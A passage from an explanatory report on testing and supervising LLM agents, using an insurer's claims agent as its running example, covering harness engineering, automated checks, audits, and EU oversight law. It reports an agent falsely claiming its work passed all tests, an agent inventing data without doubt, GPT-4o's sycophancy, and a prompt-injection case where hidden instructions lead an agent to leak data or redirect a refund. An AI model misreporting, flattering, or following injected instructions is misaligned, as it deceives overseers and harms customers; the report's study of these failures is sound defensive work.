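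Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell which change worked, but it can miss repairs that work only together. Telling the agent to check each policy's dates does nothing if the search tool hides them, and showing the dates may do little if the agent isn't told to check them. An engineer who tried each change separately might reject both. When the transcript suggests that two changes depend on each other, it makes sense to test them together and then remove each in turn.

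### Six kinds of repair

The table lists ways the insurer could have fixed the deductible error, roughly from weakest to strongest. The stronger fixes depend less on the agent's choices.

| Repair | How it would work here | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | "Take amounts only from the policy in force on the relevant date" | Minutes to write, but the agent must read it on every request | The agent overlooks it or follows a conflicting instruction |
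| Better source or tool description | The search tool shows each policy's dates and returns the current one by default | Hours or days of engineering | The dates are wrong, or the change hides something another customer needs |
| Required lookup | The agent can't state an amount until it has opened the relevant policy | An extra step, sometimes unnecessary | The agent opens the right policy but misreads it |
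| Verification tool | A program compares each amount in the reply with the policy | Engineering, upkeep and time for retries | It flags correct amounts or misses unusual wording |
| Code that blocks the action | The reply can't go out while an amount doesn't match | The same, plus delays for blocked customers | It blocks a legitimate exception |
| Narrower job | Other software inserts the deductible, and the agent never writes it | The agent does less of the work | The agent answers anyway, or the other software is wrong |

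Blocking an action is the strongest repair, but it works only when engineers can state exactly what is forbidden. They can define an amount that doesn't match a policy, but not an explanation that would confuse a customer. *Fragments* (2026), a column on software development, similarly distinguishes fuzzy rules, which suit LLMs, from objective ones.

Strong repairs also do more harm when they are wrong. If an instruction omits an exception, the agent may still do the sensible thing, but a program that blocks replies will block them for every customer to whom the exception applies. An instruction and a regression test may be enough for an error that costs $5, but the insurer should block payments to the wrong account in code, even if the agent has made that mistake only once.

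Narrowing the agent's job makes sense when the other repairs don't work or the work is easy to do another way. Bhave and colleagues asked an agent to read data points off a published graph. It ignored some points and made others up without expressing any doubt, and the researchers had to collect the data by hand.

### Harness engineering

An agent's harness is everything in it except the model, including its instructions, its tools and the code that runs them. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026) uses "harness engineering" to mean changing the harness after each mistake so that the agent won't repeat it. The change may be a new instruction or a new program, such as a script that lets the agent take screenshots of its work. The term's origin is disputed, as *Agent Harness Engineering* credits Viv Trivedy with coining it.

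*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) distinguishes guides, which steer the agent before it acts, from sensors, which give it feedback so it can correct itself. At the insurer, a clearer tool description is a guide, and a program that compares a deductible with the policy is a sensor. An agent needs both, because a guide alone gives no warning when the agent ignores it.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines of code in five months, with agents writing all of it. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what capability was missing and how to make it "legible and enforceable". They turned review comments and users' bug reports into documentation or tools. If documentation wasn't enough, they wrote the rule as code. At first the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. Later, agents regularly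 scanned for code that broke the team's rules and proposed repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

The post is good evidence that a team can work this way, but it gives no error rate, and OpenAI sells the coding agent the team used. The team let most changes through with few blocking checks because mistakes were easy to correct. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible in a team that produced changes more slowly. It would also be irresponsible at an insurer for any action that is hard to reverse, however fast the agents work.

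### Whether instruction files help

The easiest form of harness engineering is to add a line to a file of instructions. Many software projects now have a file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents read before they start work. Hashimoto wrote each line of one such file in response to something an agent had done wrong. He reports that the lines "almost completely resolved" these problems, though this is one developer's impression and isn't backed by a comparison.

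Controlled tests have been less favourable to instruction files. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four models 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. On the 138 tasks, the average success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' files than with no file, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With model-written files, the rate was 2 points lower than with no file on those tasks and 0.5 points lower on the popular projects, and both differences could also be due to chance. The model-written files raised the cost of a task by 20–23%.

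Agents generally followed the files' instructions, so disobedience doesn't explain these results. They used a software tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Most of the files they were given included an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help them find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that a file should contain only what an agent couldn't learn from the rest of the project.

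*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness in three projects, though it could have missed a gain of up to 10–15 points. But one way of supplying the instructions reduced unnecessary runs of the full test suite.

These findings don't refute Hashimoto, because a general description of a project is different from a line that corrects a repeated mistake. The tests in these studies also measured whether the code worked, whereas many instructions concern a project's conventions. METR's maintainers rejected some working code for ignoring such conventions, so an instruction file could be useful without raising the test score. The insurer should therefore write an instruction only after a failure, and then measure whether that kind of failure becomes less common.

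Bhave and colleagues worked roughly this way on TMAP8, an Idaho National Laboratory program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive fuel, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. They used agents to add two problems that test the program against published experiments. Their AGENTS.md file contained instructions for testing, documenting and recording each change, and as failures appeared, they kept a public list of improvements to make. One was to explain that the project distinguishes tests that take more than about two seconds from shorter ones, because nobody had written this down for the agents.

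In long sessions, the agents neglected instructions that were plainly in the file. Bhave and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing compulsory steps with hooks, which are small programs that run automatically whenever someone submits a change. For instance, a hook can attach the record of the agent's session even if the agent skips that step. The file also couldn't cover mistakes nobody had foreseen. One agent left a term out of an equation because the original paper was ambiguous about it. Automated checks alone missed the omission, which a person found through review and extensive testing.

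Bhave and colleagues believe that the file reduced hallucinations, but they didn't compare results with and without it. The task took about six hours with an agent, while a similar one had once taken an experienced contributor four or five days, but that wasn't a controlled comparison either.

### Checks that run as code

A program can check an action before the agent takes it. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that examine each tool call an agent proposes, together with the agent's plan. The guardrails allow the call, block it or return a correction, such as a message that the customer's ID is missing. The agent can then revise the call and try again, up to a set number of times. Lopopolo's team similarly wrote error messages that explained how to fix the error.

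False alarms waste less time when the agent rechecks a flagged reply than when a person does. Suppose 4,000 of the insurer's monthly replies state an amount, and 30 of those amounts are wrong. A verification tool catches 28 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the correct replies, or about 79. If staff had to review every flagged reply, about three quarters of that work would be wasted. If the flag instead makes the agent reopen the policy, most false alarms take only a few seconds to resolve. But the agent may change a correct amount to clear the flag, so engineers should test what it does after a false alarm as well as how often false alarms occur.

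Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, ran automated checkers on code that four agents had written. The checkers flagged 31 places, all of them false alarms. The agents had made no errors of the kinds the checkers looked for, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the checkers catch such errors.

Dhuri also tested a gate, written as ordinary code, that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service. Agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate stopped all 11 requests. This is unsurprising because Dhuri could specify the forbidden requests exactly. For an insurer, the harder part is making sure the list of forbidden actions is complete.

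What a verification tool can catch depends on what it compares:

- **Citations.** A program can easily confirm that a cited document exists. People often fail to do this. Bhave and colleagues cite an analysis of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, which found more than 100 invented references in 53 papers. The authors and several reviewers had missed every one. A person or an LLM judge must still check that the document supports the claim.
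- **Calculations.** If a customer cancels an $80 monthly policy with 18 of 30 days left, a program can confirm that the refund should be $48. It won't notice that the agent used the wrong cancellation date.
- **Written policy.** A program can refuse a refund above a limit or a payment made before an identity check. Even with such checks, the agent in *Reason Less, Verify More* still failed more than half of its trials, because stopping a wrong action doesn't always lead the agent to the right one.

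A formal-logic check is a more elaborate policy check in which engineers write the policy as precise statements and a program works out what follows from them. In "Slow leak", if the customer says the leak began two months ago, the program can show that a promise of cover contradicts the 14-day limit. If nobody has asked when the leak began, the program can't determine whether it is covered, but it can prompt the agent to ask.

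The weak point is the translation from ordinary language. If the engineers misread the 14-day rule, the program will apply their mistake to everyone. And if the customer says the leak started "a while back", something has to turn that phrase into a date. When an LLM does this, the result may be wrong even if the check's logic is correct.

### Rules that conflict or go out of date

If every failure adds a rule, the rules will eventually conflict. Two rules conflicted by accident in Dhuri's experiment, in which four coding agents worked with a 278-word rules file and hidden tests measured the result. One rule required the agents to add keys that let software recognise a repeated request, so that it doesn't, for example, make the same payment twice. Another required them to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't specify such keys.

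Three agents followed the task, and their scores moved by less than 2.5 points. The fourth, Codex CLI, followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It scored 100% with an unrelated file of the same length, so the rules caused the drop, not the extra text. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written itself did pass, but it had failed more than half of the hidden tests.

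Dhuri ran each combination only once, and the 11 steps came from four small projects. The hidden tests also reflect Dhuri's own view of which rule should have taken priority, so someone who ranked the rules differently might not count Codex CLI as wrong. But the insurer could still easily create the same problem. "Keep replies under 100 words" and "State every exclusion that applies" are both sensible rules, but a reply to a customer with five exclusions may not be able to follow both.

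A long list of rules causes other problems. Lopopolo's team first tried one large AGENTS.md file. It left less room for the task, the agents couldn't identify the most important rules, and outdated rules stayed in it. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that mainly points to other documents. Programs check that those documents are up to date, and an agent regularly looks for outdated ones.

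*AgentGuard* (2026) offers a stricter format, in which each rule has five parts. The insurer's rule about expired policies might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| When | The agent is about to state an amount or a condition from a policy |
| Do not | Take it from a policy that isn't in force today |
| Unless | The customer is asking about an earlier date |
| Instead | Open the policy that was in force on that date or, if the customer gave none, today |
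| Apply at | Before the reply goes to the customer |

The "unless" line would have prevented the insurer's first, faulty repair. *AgentGuard* merges two rules only if they restrict the same decision under equivalent conditions and require the same safe response. If they require different responses, it keeps them separate or makes their conditions more precise. Each rule links to the failures that led to it.

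Those links make it easier to remove rules, because engineers can take one out, run the cases that led to it and see whether the failures come back. *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*, a blog post about an agent that runs more than 30 sessions a day, uses this kind of comparison to decide which of the agent's lessons to keep. It also repeats a principle from Anthropic, that each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone. When Anthropic moved to Opus 4.6, it dropped a step that divided long jobs into short stages, because the model no longer needed it. A change of model is therefore a good time to look for rules to delete.

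Testing rules by removing them one at a time can take many trials and give misleading results. With 40 rules and 500 cases, running every case once without each rule takes 20,000 trials. At the usual 5% significance level, about two of the 40 rules would seem to matter by chance even if none did. If two rules prevent the same error, removing either one will change nothing, so engineers should delete only one and then test the other again. If a rule prevents a rare but severe error, such as a payment to the wrong account, they should keep it even if a few dozen trials without it go well.

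### Repairs that fit only the test

An engineer could make the agent pass "Old deductible" by telling it that phone policies have a $250 deductible. Nobody would do this on purpose, but it is easy to write a less obvious version by accident. If the practice folder labels the old policy "2025", an agent told to ignore documents with "2025" in the title will pass the test but fail with customers whose policies began in December 2025 and are still in force.

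Mullen and Gunderman suggest letting an LLM rewrite an agent's instructions until a failing test passes, using the rest of the suite to check that nothing else breaks. This is quick, but it makes a narrow fix more likely, because an LLM that tries enough versions may find one that works only for that test. The rest of the suite won't show whether the repair works for other customers.

Chong and colleagues tried feeding an agent's errors back to it as instructions. Most measures improved on a set of everyday tasks, such as sending messages and setting reminders. Results were mixed on five airline tasks chosen because agents did badly on them. With GPT-4.1 and a simulated customer who gave incomplete information, the unedited error descriptions lowered a score for early progress by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while notes edited by a person raised it by 0.08.

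Even the gains call for caution because the score, like pass@k, counted only the best of 20 trials. Chong and colleagues had also used at least one of the five airline tasks to find errors, so the improvement there may partly reflect their earlier work on the same problem.

A fix that addresses a whole class of failures is less likely to fit only a single case. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that writes a rule after each incident and refines it if similar incidents continue. In 100 tasks for an agent acting in a physical environment, incidents fell from 67 in the first round to 5 in the second and 2 in the third. The system needed only 11 rules, so each must have prevented several incidents on average. But the tasks all carried similar risks, so this is weak evidence that the rules would help with new risks. The incident counts also don't measure how many safe plans the rules blocked.

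To find out whether a repair works for similar cases, someone who didn't write it should produce new ones. For expired policies, these could include a policy renewed yesterday, one that starts next week and a customer with two insured phones. If the agent passes ten such cases, the insurer can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 26% for that kind of request. If it passes 30, the limit falls to about 10%.

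The held-out set checks all the repairs together. Suppose the agent fails 12 of the 300 cases visible to engineers and 4 of the 100 hidden from them, or 4% of each. After a month of repairs, it fails only 2 of the visible cases but still fails 4 of the hidden ones. The repairs have mostly helped the agent pass the visible cases. The insurer should expect it to fail about 4% of similar new requests, not 0.7%. With only 100 hidden cases, though, the true rate could be from about 1% to 10%.

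## Where human review still belongs

If releases depend on a test gate, the insurer's staff no longer read every reply, but they still write the answer key, compare the LLM judges' verdicts with experts', look for kinds of failure that no test covers, and audit the agent's live work. They also make the decisions where a mistake would do too much harm.

### The work behind a test score

At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the testing software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the test cases and run them. The company's guide suggests that salespeople and customer-success managers also write cases, because they are close to users. At the insurer, claims handlers would write the cases and decide what counts as a correct answer.

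The guide reserves formal grading by trained raters for calibrating LLM judges and for outputs whose quality is a matter of opinion. Descript, one of its examples, first graded its video-editing agent's work by hand, then moved to LLM judges that apply its product team's criteria, and people still check those judges periodically. The insurer should repeat such a check whenever it changes a judge's model or instructions, because the catch rate it measured for the old judge may not hold for the new one.

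People also have to read transcripts. Anthropic doesn't accept a test score until someone has read some of the transcripts behind it, and it recommends reading a sample every week after launch. A reader can notice faults that nobody thought to test. Suppose the agent opens customers' full claims histories to answer questions about payment dates. Its answers are right and no records change, so it passes every test, but the transcript shows that it looks at private data it doesn't need.

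If a problem occurred in 2% of an agent's conversations, someone who read 50 random transcripts would have about a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. Reading 50 a week would raise the chance to 98% within four weeks, although the reader would still have to recognise it as a problem.

### Routing and a monthly audit

Every team in Pan and colleagues' interviews that used LLM judges combined them with human review, as described earlier for insurance approvals. Experts receive the responses for which the judge's confidence is lowest, and people check a random share of the rest.

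In the earlier insurer example, staff review the 2,000 least confident replies, which contain 70 of the month's 100 errors. The other 8,000 go out unreviewed and contain the remaining 30. The insurer doesn't know how many errors it missed, so it needs to audit a random sample of those replies to estimate the number. The table shows what audits of different sizes could detect. The third and fourth columns give the most errors the 8,000 replies could plausibly contain, at 95% confidence, if the audit finds none.

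| Replies audited a month | Chance of including at least one of the 30 errors | Errors possible after a clean audit | The same, if auditors catch only 60% of errors | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | about 240 | about 400 | 25 hours |
| 300 | 68% | about 80 | about 130 | 75 hours |
| 800 | 96% | about 30 | about 50 | 200 hours |

The insurer could reasonably audit 800 replies in the first month and after every change of model, and 300 in other months. If an audit of 300 finds no errors, the error rate among the confident replies is probably below about 1%. That isn't enough to confirm the insurer's 99.5% target, but the insurer can pool results from three months in which the agent didn't change. If 900 audited replies contain no errors, the rate is probably below 0.33%, or about 27 errors a month.

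The larger audit is much better at detecting a decline. It would include three errors in a typical month and nine if errors tripled. If the insurer investigated whenever it found seven or more, it would notice the tripling about 80% of the time and have a false alarm in about 3% of normal months. With 300 replies and a similar false alarm rate, it would notice the tripling less than half the time.

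These figures assume that auditors catch the errors in the replies they check. Reviewers who start from a fluent draft miss many subtle errors, so an auditor should work out the answer from the customer's policy before reading the agent's reply. The auditor also shouldn't see the judge's confidence score. This takes longer than ordinary review, so the table uses 15 minutes per audited reply. Even so, reviewing 2,000 replies at 4.5 minutes each and auditing 300 would take 225 hours a month, compared with 750 hours to review all 10,000.

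### Errors made with confidence

If the insurer skipped the audit and had experts review only the doubtful replies, it would save 75 hours a month but have no way to find the errors that its judge accepts with high confidence.

Suppose the agent misreads the 14-day rule for leaks and the judge's instructions contain the same mistake. The agent gives 40 customers a wrong answer each month, and the judge accepts them all with high confidence. None of these answers reaches an expert, and the doubtful replies that experts do review show no sign of the mistake. A random audit of 300 confident replies has about a 78% chance of including at least one of the 40, and two such audits have a 95% chance.

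Models do make errors like this. One of the LLM overseers described earlier was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one. The agent that invented data points for Bhave and colleagues expressed no doubt about them either.

The equation with a missing term, from the same project, shows why rechecking the source may not be enough, since the ambiguity was in the original paper. The omission made the simulation overestimate how much tritium stayed trapped in the material. Bhave and colleagues argue that agents tend to reproduce a source's mistakes, and that independent human review is necessary because people can reason beyond the source. This is a good reason to have an experienced claims handler do the audit, since someone who only compares the reply with the policy could miss a mistake in the policy.

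### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in automated tests, and that the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update mainly because of the users' response. It began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after releasing it, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

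Willison (2025) thinks, in a blog post, that the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the expert testers. That seems right for this release, but the release is weaker evidence for trusting expert judgement in general. The testers sensed a problem without identifying it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine.

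The A/B test also relied on human judgement, and its result was misleading. OpenAI thinks training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made it more agreeable. An insurer that judged its agent by customer ratings could have the same problem, because a customer who is told "You're covered" will probably rate the agent higher than one who is told about an exclusion.

In response, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over testers' concerns even when the measurements look good. It also made hallucination a possible reason to block a launch. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to decide launches.

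The insurer could adopt a similar rule for the conflict described earlier, in which the agent scores 99% but a claims handler thinks its answers on water damage are unsafe. The handler could delay the release for a few days if they point to the replies that worry them. Engineers would then turn those replies into test cases, and other experts would grade them without knowing about the dispute.

### A coding agent that got worse

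Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three changes that made its coding agent worse. Users had been complaining for weeks. According to Fortune (2026), some had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

| Change | In effect | Result of checks before release | What led Anthropic to reverse or fix it |
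|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten delays | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results and much shorter delays | Users said they preferred better results |
| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour; a bug made this happen on every later turn | March 26 to April 10 | No fault found | User reports, then more than a week of investigation |
| An instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | No decline in several weeks of testing | A broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop |

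The three faults support different conclusions about testing. Before the first change, the tests correctly showed that quality would fall a little. Anthropic then misjudged how much quality its users would give up for speed, a judgment that people have to make even with test results. The third fault exposed a gap in test coverage, since a broader set of tests found it.

The second fault is the most troubling for both sides of this debate because it got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and employees' own use of the product. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. A better automated reviewer might have caught it, although a test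 on one known bug is limited evidence.

Users rather than reviewers noticed the decline. Claude Code's users see its work closely and could tell it had become forgetful and repetitive. The insurer's customers usually miss subtle errors, so their complaints would be a much less reliable warning. Anthropic was also slow to recognize the problem from complaints, because at first it had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback.

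Anthropic's remedies include running a broad set of tests on every change to the agent's standing instructions, releasing risky changes gradually and having more employees use the same version as the public. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed release agents to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and staff can step in. If the insurer gave each new version to 10% of its customers for a month, a fault that its tests missed would affect about 1,000 requests instead of 10,000.

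Neither incident shows how often people notice faults that tests miss. Companies publicly explain releases that go wrong, but they have less reason to write about a bad version that a test blocked.

### Approving the result of several steps

A person should still approve actions that are costly or hard to undo. At the insurer, these might be the 100 monthly refunds above $500 and the roughly 120 fraud accusations, most of them false, in the earlier example. That is about 220 decisions a month, or ten each working day, few enough for staff to give each some attention.

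Some actions don't need approval because engineers can block the agent from taking them. One of Pan's teams gave its agent read-only access to live systems, so it can write bug reports for engineers but can't change anything.

A person who has to approve an agent's action may need to see more than the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note that contains hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice data into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse.

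The insurer could have the same problem with a refund. Suppose a customer asks for a $700 refund to the card she paid with. The agent reads an email containing different bank details, adds them to her profile, and asks an employee to approve "$700 to the account on file". A more useful request would read: "This refund would go to an account that the agent added today from an email. The customer asked for it to go to her card."

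Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact proposed action, taken from a record that the agent can't write to. A short statement, with links to the evidence, then describes the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. To produce the statement, a monitoring program tracks which files and data went into each new file.

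Eighty unpaid volunteers tried the screen, 20 for each of four designs. Each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
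| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, people who saw the consequence approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the new layout may have made no difference. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

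The catch rates would probably be lower at work, where far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe. Still, using the extra information takes little time when there are few decisions. At 33 seconds each, the insurer's 100 large refunds would take less than an hour a month.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitoring program without human reviewers, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they used it to block actions automatically, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. So when a program can tell that an action breaks an explicit instruction, the insurer should block the action rather than ask a person, who might approve it. The program labels actions "unknown" when their history is incomplete, and those are better cases to send to a person.

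### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for human oversight and accuracy in systems it classes as high-risk. The insurer's agent probably isn't one of them, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not answering questions about phone and home policies.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the start date at December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and at August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly after it. Systems intended for public authorities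 must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the current text on oversight, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that the organisation using the system must give its overseers enough training, authority and support.

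The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life. Providers must state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it. The article sets no minimum score and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

A high-risk system must meet both the accuracy and the human oversight requirements, so passing tests can't replace oversight. Article 14 says oversight matters particularly where risks "persist despite the application of other requirements", which include accuracy. But it requires a person to approve each output only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For other high-risk uses, tests, random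 audits, human approval of serious decisions and a way to stop the agent could plausibly be enough together, although courts and regulators haven't yet had to apply these duties.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. An organisation could partly answer this by planting errors and recording how many its staff catch. That record would be better evidence of effective oversight than a signature on every reply.

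Some organisations have stricter rules. The quality plan for the software that Bhave and colleagues work on draws on a nuclear-industry standard and requires an independent person to verify each change. An AI agent cannot replace that person, even if it was designed to find faults in other agents' work. The person who directs an agent counts as the author of its changes, so someone else must verify them. Each change must also pass the full test suite before the independent reviewer looks at it. The insurer could require the same independent verification for changes to its answer key and payment limits, which are rare but can affect every customer.
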